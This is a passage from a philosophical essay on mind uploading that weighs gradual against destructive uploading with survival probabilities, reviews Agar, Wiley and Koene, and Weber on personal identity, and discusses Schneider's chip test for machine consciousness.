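The 0.8 doesn't cancel if the two methods leave Dave on different hardware. Suppose he takes integrated information theory seriously and thinks a network of artificial neurons has a 0.8 chance of being conscious, but an ordinary computer running a simulation has only 0.5. Nanotransfer that sends all the processing by radio to an ordinary computer then gives him 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A destructive scan used to build a network of artificial neurons gives him 0.8 × 0.5, also 0.40, so on these numbers the hardware matters as much as the method.

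A person may die while waiting for gradual uploading, so delay lowers the chance of survival just as the risk of technical failure does. Suppose Dave is old and ill, and a clinic offers destructive uploading today. If the two procedures are equally likely to succeed technically, waiting for gradual uploading is better only if he has more than a 62.5% chance of living until it becomes available.

He could also improve his odds by having the devices record his whole brain before they replace anything. If the replacement then failed, someone could start a copy from the recording, and on the psychological view he would still survive. As long as the recording is as good as a destructive scan, this plan is safer than destructive uploading, no matter how unlikely the replacement is to succeed. But if the devices misread neurons, they would ruin both the copy and the replacement.

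Nondestructive uploading is even safer in one sense, since it leaves the original person, Dave, alive. But Chalmers is comparing ways to leave the biological brain behind, and if the pessimists are right that the upload is only a copy, Dave would remain in the body he wanted to leave.

None of this shows that Dave should upload at all. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nick Agar sets the metaphysics aside and argues that uploading is irrational for humans because nobody can eliminate the risk that it will fail. He models this argument on Pascal's wager and calls it Searle's wager. The risk is a reason for a healthy person to wait. Suppose staying biological is safe and death counts as zero. Gradual uploading, with a 0.64 chance of survival, is then worth choosing only if life as an upload would be more than about 1.6 times as good as staying biological. For destructive uploading,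 it would have to be more than 2.5 times as good.

But a risk that nobody can eliminate does not by itself make a choice irrational. People reasonably accept dangerous surgery when their illness is more dangerous. Agar's conclusion therefore depends on how bad the alternative to uploading is. The alternative Chalmers has in mind is an increasingly slow biological life among much faster minds.

### Wiley and Koene's case against the preference

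Dave's calculation favours gradual uploading only because he gives some weight to a view on which it preserves him and destructive uploading does not. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that we have no good reason to hold any such view. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Their conclusion therefore concerns only identity, and they explicitly exclude practical risks.

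They link the two procedures through instant replacement, comparing first distances and then speeds. Even an artificial neuron inside the skull is about 10 to 100 microns from the cell it replaces, so the cell's function still jumps a short distance.

They add that these tiny jumps come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres across the whole brain (860 to 8,600 kilometres for 86 billion neurons). But this total doesn't mean much. If 50,000 people in a stadium each move one seat to the left, they cover about 25 kilometres between them, though each person has moved only half a metre. Their argument is better without the sum, since even a move of 50 microns counts as a jump.

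Someone who thinks that only slow replacement works has to accept either an exact speed at which replacement becomes fatal or a blend, say 70% of the old person and 30% of a new one. Wiley and Koene can just about imagine a person partly surviving, but not a procedure that creates a fraction of a new person. They also think that appealing to the stream of consciousness doesn't help, because nobody has explained why a stream should survive one procedure and not another when the two differ only in speed.

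The argument for gradual uploading looks like a sorites argument. Its defenders can reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, and the puzzle is only where the change happens, whereas people disagree about whether the two ends of the uploading process differ at all. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply calls the argument a sorites, but it doesn't show that the ends are the same. People who favour gradual uploading need an independent reason to think they are.

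Wiley and Koene think that without a reason to tie identity to distance or speed, we should accept the simpler theory that it depends on neither. A link between identity and speed would make no physical difference to the upload, so nobody could detect it. But the same objection applies to their own recommendation that we regard both procedures as preserving the person. Nobody could detect whether the person had survived, because a new person with the same memories would behave identically. If we should drop every claim about identity that nobody could test, we end up closer to the deflationary view than to optimism.

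### Weber's reason for thinking that speed matters

Weber offers an independent reason, based on immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones from within. He first notes that Wiley and Koene seem to treat identity as depending only on what the earlier and later things are like in themselves. That view cannot be right, because an exact duplicate of someone's future self that had no causal connection to them would not be them. So the fact that both procedures produce the same artificial brain does not settle much, because what matters is how the brain came about.

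He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts. A new part becomes "old", meaning that the object has incorporated it, after three units of time. The level of immanent causation is the share of old parts among those that cause the object's next state. If someone replaces one part per unit of time, then after ten units three parts are still new, and the level is 97%. The level is 85% at five parts per unit and 70% at ten.

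Weber's figures follow a simple rule. If a new part takes time *a* to become an old one and the whole replacement takes time *T*, then once the process is under way

level of immanent causation = 1 − a/T

as long as T is at least as long as a. Replacing one part per unit takes 100 units, and 1 − 3/100 is 97%. When T falls to a, the level reaches zero, just as it does in instant replacement.

It is hard to say what *a* is for a brain. Weber says that artificial neurons become old parts by taking an active role in the brain's functioning, but he does not say how long this takes. If it takes a second, a ten-hour procedure scores more than 99.99% and a one-minute procedure still scores about 98%, so Chalmers could safely make the process much faster. If it takes a month, a 100-month procedure scores 99% and a ten-hour procedure would be no better than a scan. A defender of gradual uploading therefore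 needs to know more about incorporation before telling a patient how slow the procedure must be.

Weber's positive argument also needs a theory of persons, and he distinguishes two psychological ones. The wide theory lets a person's later mental states come from the earlier ones by any causal route, so the person survives both gradual and all-at-once replacement. The narrow theory requires the same mental hardware to carry those states. Weber considers the narrow theory arguably the standard view, and thinks the hardware persists if it is changed from neurons to silicon bit by bit, but not if it is replaced all at once. His argument therefore won't persuade people who hold the wide theory or who think the hardware has to stay alive.

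Weber accepts that, for exact rates and blends, he must allow either a sharp boundary or some cases in which survival is indeterminate. He prefers a threshold above which survival is complete, with borderline cases only below it, and thinks the threshold itself may be vague. He suggests that we resist the idea of borderline survival because we imagine our futures from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline case of experience. The survival of a tree or a car can also be indeterminate, so he argues that Wiley and Koene's theory is less simple because it makes persons an exception.

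Another worry about scanning is that it can produce many copies. Wiley and Koene reply that some forms of replacement could also leave the original brain intact, so the possibility of a duplicate is not a problem for scanning alone. They recommend saying that a person can split into several equal successors. Weber (2025), in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism*, also thinks it plausible that one person could become several distinct people, so his preference for gradual uploading does not rest on the possibility of copies.

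Neither side has a conclusive argument, but Dave can choose between the methods without one. If Wiley and Koene are right, he has to move his 0.3 from the view that separates the two methods to either the psychological view, which makes both chances 0.64, or the living-brain view, which makes both 0.40. Either way, destructive uploading is no better than gradual uploading. If he thinks Weber might be right, he still has a reason to choose the gradual form. Weber claims little more than this, saying that he would choose it too and that the preference is not irrational.

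Wiley and Koene's argument matters in practice. The more Dave believes it, the closer the break-even point gets to 100%, and the more he should care about which procedure the engineers can carry out.

### What the word of an upload is worth

Chalmers expects that once people have partly uploaded friends, suspecting them of being zombies will seem like suspecting people of another ethnicity or gender.

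He is probably right about what people will believe, but it wouldn't follow that they had learned anything. Dave starts with a 0.8 chance that uploads are conscious. Since an isomorph would say "I'm still here" in either case, the chance after hearing it is

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

A thousand such reports would leave it at 0.8. They would only confirm that the chips work as the engineers intended.

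The comparison with ethnicity and gender does not close this gap. Doubting that other people are conscious is absurd partly because they have the same kind of brain as the doubter. A partial upload differs from the doubter in exactly the respect that biological theorists think matters.

If a chip replaced part of Dave's visual cortex for a week and he then got his own neurons back, his memory would also fail to show whether he had seen colour that week, because he would remember seeing it either way.

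The prediction matters more on the extreme deflationary view, where survival depends only on whom people care about. But however much its friends care about the upload, they are wrong about it if it has no experiences.

### Schneider's chip test

Susan Schneider argued in the symposium that people cannot survive gradual uploading, but she thinks it could at least help test for consciousness. She proposed a chip test in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, and Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Surgeons suppress the activity of a small region of someone's brain and let a chip take over. The person then introspects and reports whether any part of their experience has gone. The surgeons stop if it has, and otherwise go on to the next region. The test succeeds if they replace the whole brain without the person noticing any loss.

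Each region replaced by a chip must be smaller than anything a theory under consideration treats as the crucial basis of consciousness, so that any loss is gradual and the person can still report it. Schneider does not think the chips will match neurons in every microscopic detail, and she leaves open how closely they could match at larger scales. She also allows that one chip might fail only because the engineers made a mistake.

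According to Big Think's *Artificial You*, if designers spent ten years trying chips made of silicon and other materials, and patients always reported deficits, that would be strong evidence that machines built from those materials are not conscious. If the chips worked, machines with the same material and design might be conscious, and people would have to test them very carefully.

Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test has an "audience problem", similar to the one Schwitzgebel finds in the replacement argument. Only people who distrust the reports of a fully silicon person need the test, and they have no good reason to trust a patient who is 60% or 90% silicon.

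Changing one's theory of introspection does not remove the sceptic's doubt. Some philosophers think genuine introspection cannot be wrong because it contains the experience it is about. Sceptics who hold this view should doubt whether a partly silicon patient is really introspecting. Others think introspection is fallible, and sceptics among them should worry that the chips' signals mislead it, as they might mislead Joe. Udell and Schwitzgebel add that going slowly is no protection, since people sometimes fall into error more easily by gradual steps than all at once.

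Failures are also hard to interpret. If a patient reports that half their vision has gone dark, the chip must be affecting the rest of the brain differently from the neurons it replaced. Ten years of such reports might show that silicon cannot support consciousness, or only that nobody had yet built a good enough substitute. This ambiguity may not matter much to someone considering uploading, because either result would be a good reason to refuse.

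Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a more modest use for the test. A copy made all at once might behave like the original but work quite differently inside, for example by passing signals in only one direction where a brain sends them back and forth. Replacing a brain region by region could expose such differences, because each chip would have to work with the tissue around it. Gradual uploading therefore has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on any theory of identity, since the patient and the surgeons can notice a functional fault and stop while most of the brain is still there.

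### Enhancing the mind one part at a time

A perfect upload might think faster than the original person, but no better. Anyone who uploads to keep up with superintelligent machines will also want to improve the upload, perhaps until it has a wholly different cognitive architecture. Chalmers thinks the question of survival is again easiest to answer if the change is gradual. If engineers overhaul his mind one component at a time, and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, he thinks it reasonable to say that he survives.

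Even a wide psychological theorist has reason to go slowly when the aim is a different kind of mind, because a sudden change might leave few psychological links between the person before and the person after. An exact copy would keep the memories and character at any speed. If Dave acquires a much larger memory one month and a new way of reasoning the next, he can get used to each change, and each later Dave can remember deciding to make it.

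A mind that changes continuously can still end up with little in common with the original. Wiley and Koene mention Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century puzzle about an officer who at each stage of life remembers the one before, but in old age has forgotten his childhood. They say he has plainly survived, even if nothing is left of the child's identity in the sense of shared psychological states. Chalmers's rule for enhancement implies the same. But enhancement, unlike ageing, is optional for Dave, and he might reasonably refuse a series of small improvements if the mind at the end would care about nothing he cares about now.

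Enhancement also falls outside the argument that uploads are conscious, because it changes the organization of the mind. If the engineers replaced a component with one that worked differently, Dave's experience might change or fade without contradicting Chalmers's principle. Dave's reports could be more informative here than after an exact replacement, because his functioning would have changed and he might notice the difference. They still could not settle the matter, because the engineers might want to redesign the component he uses to introspect.
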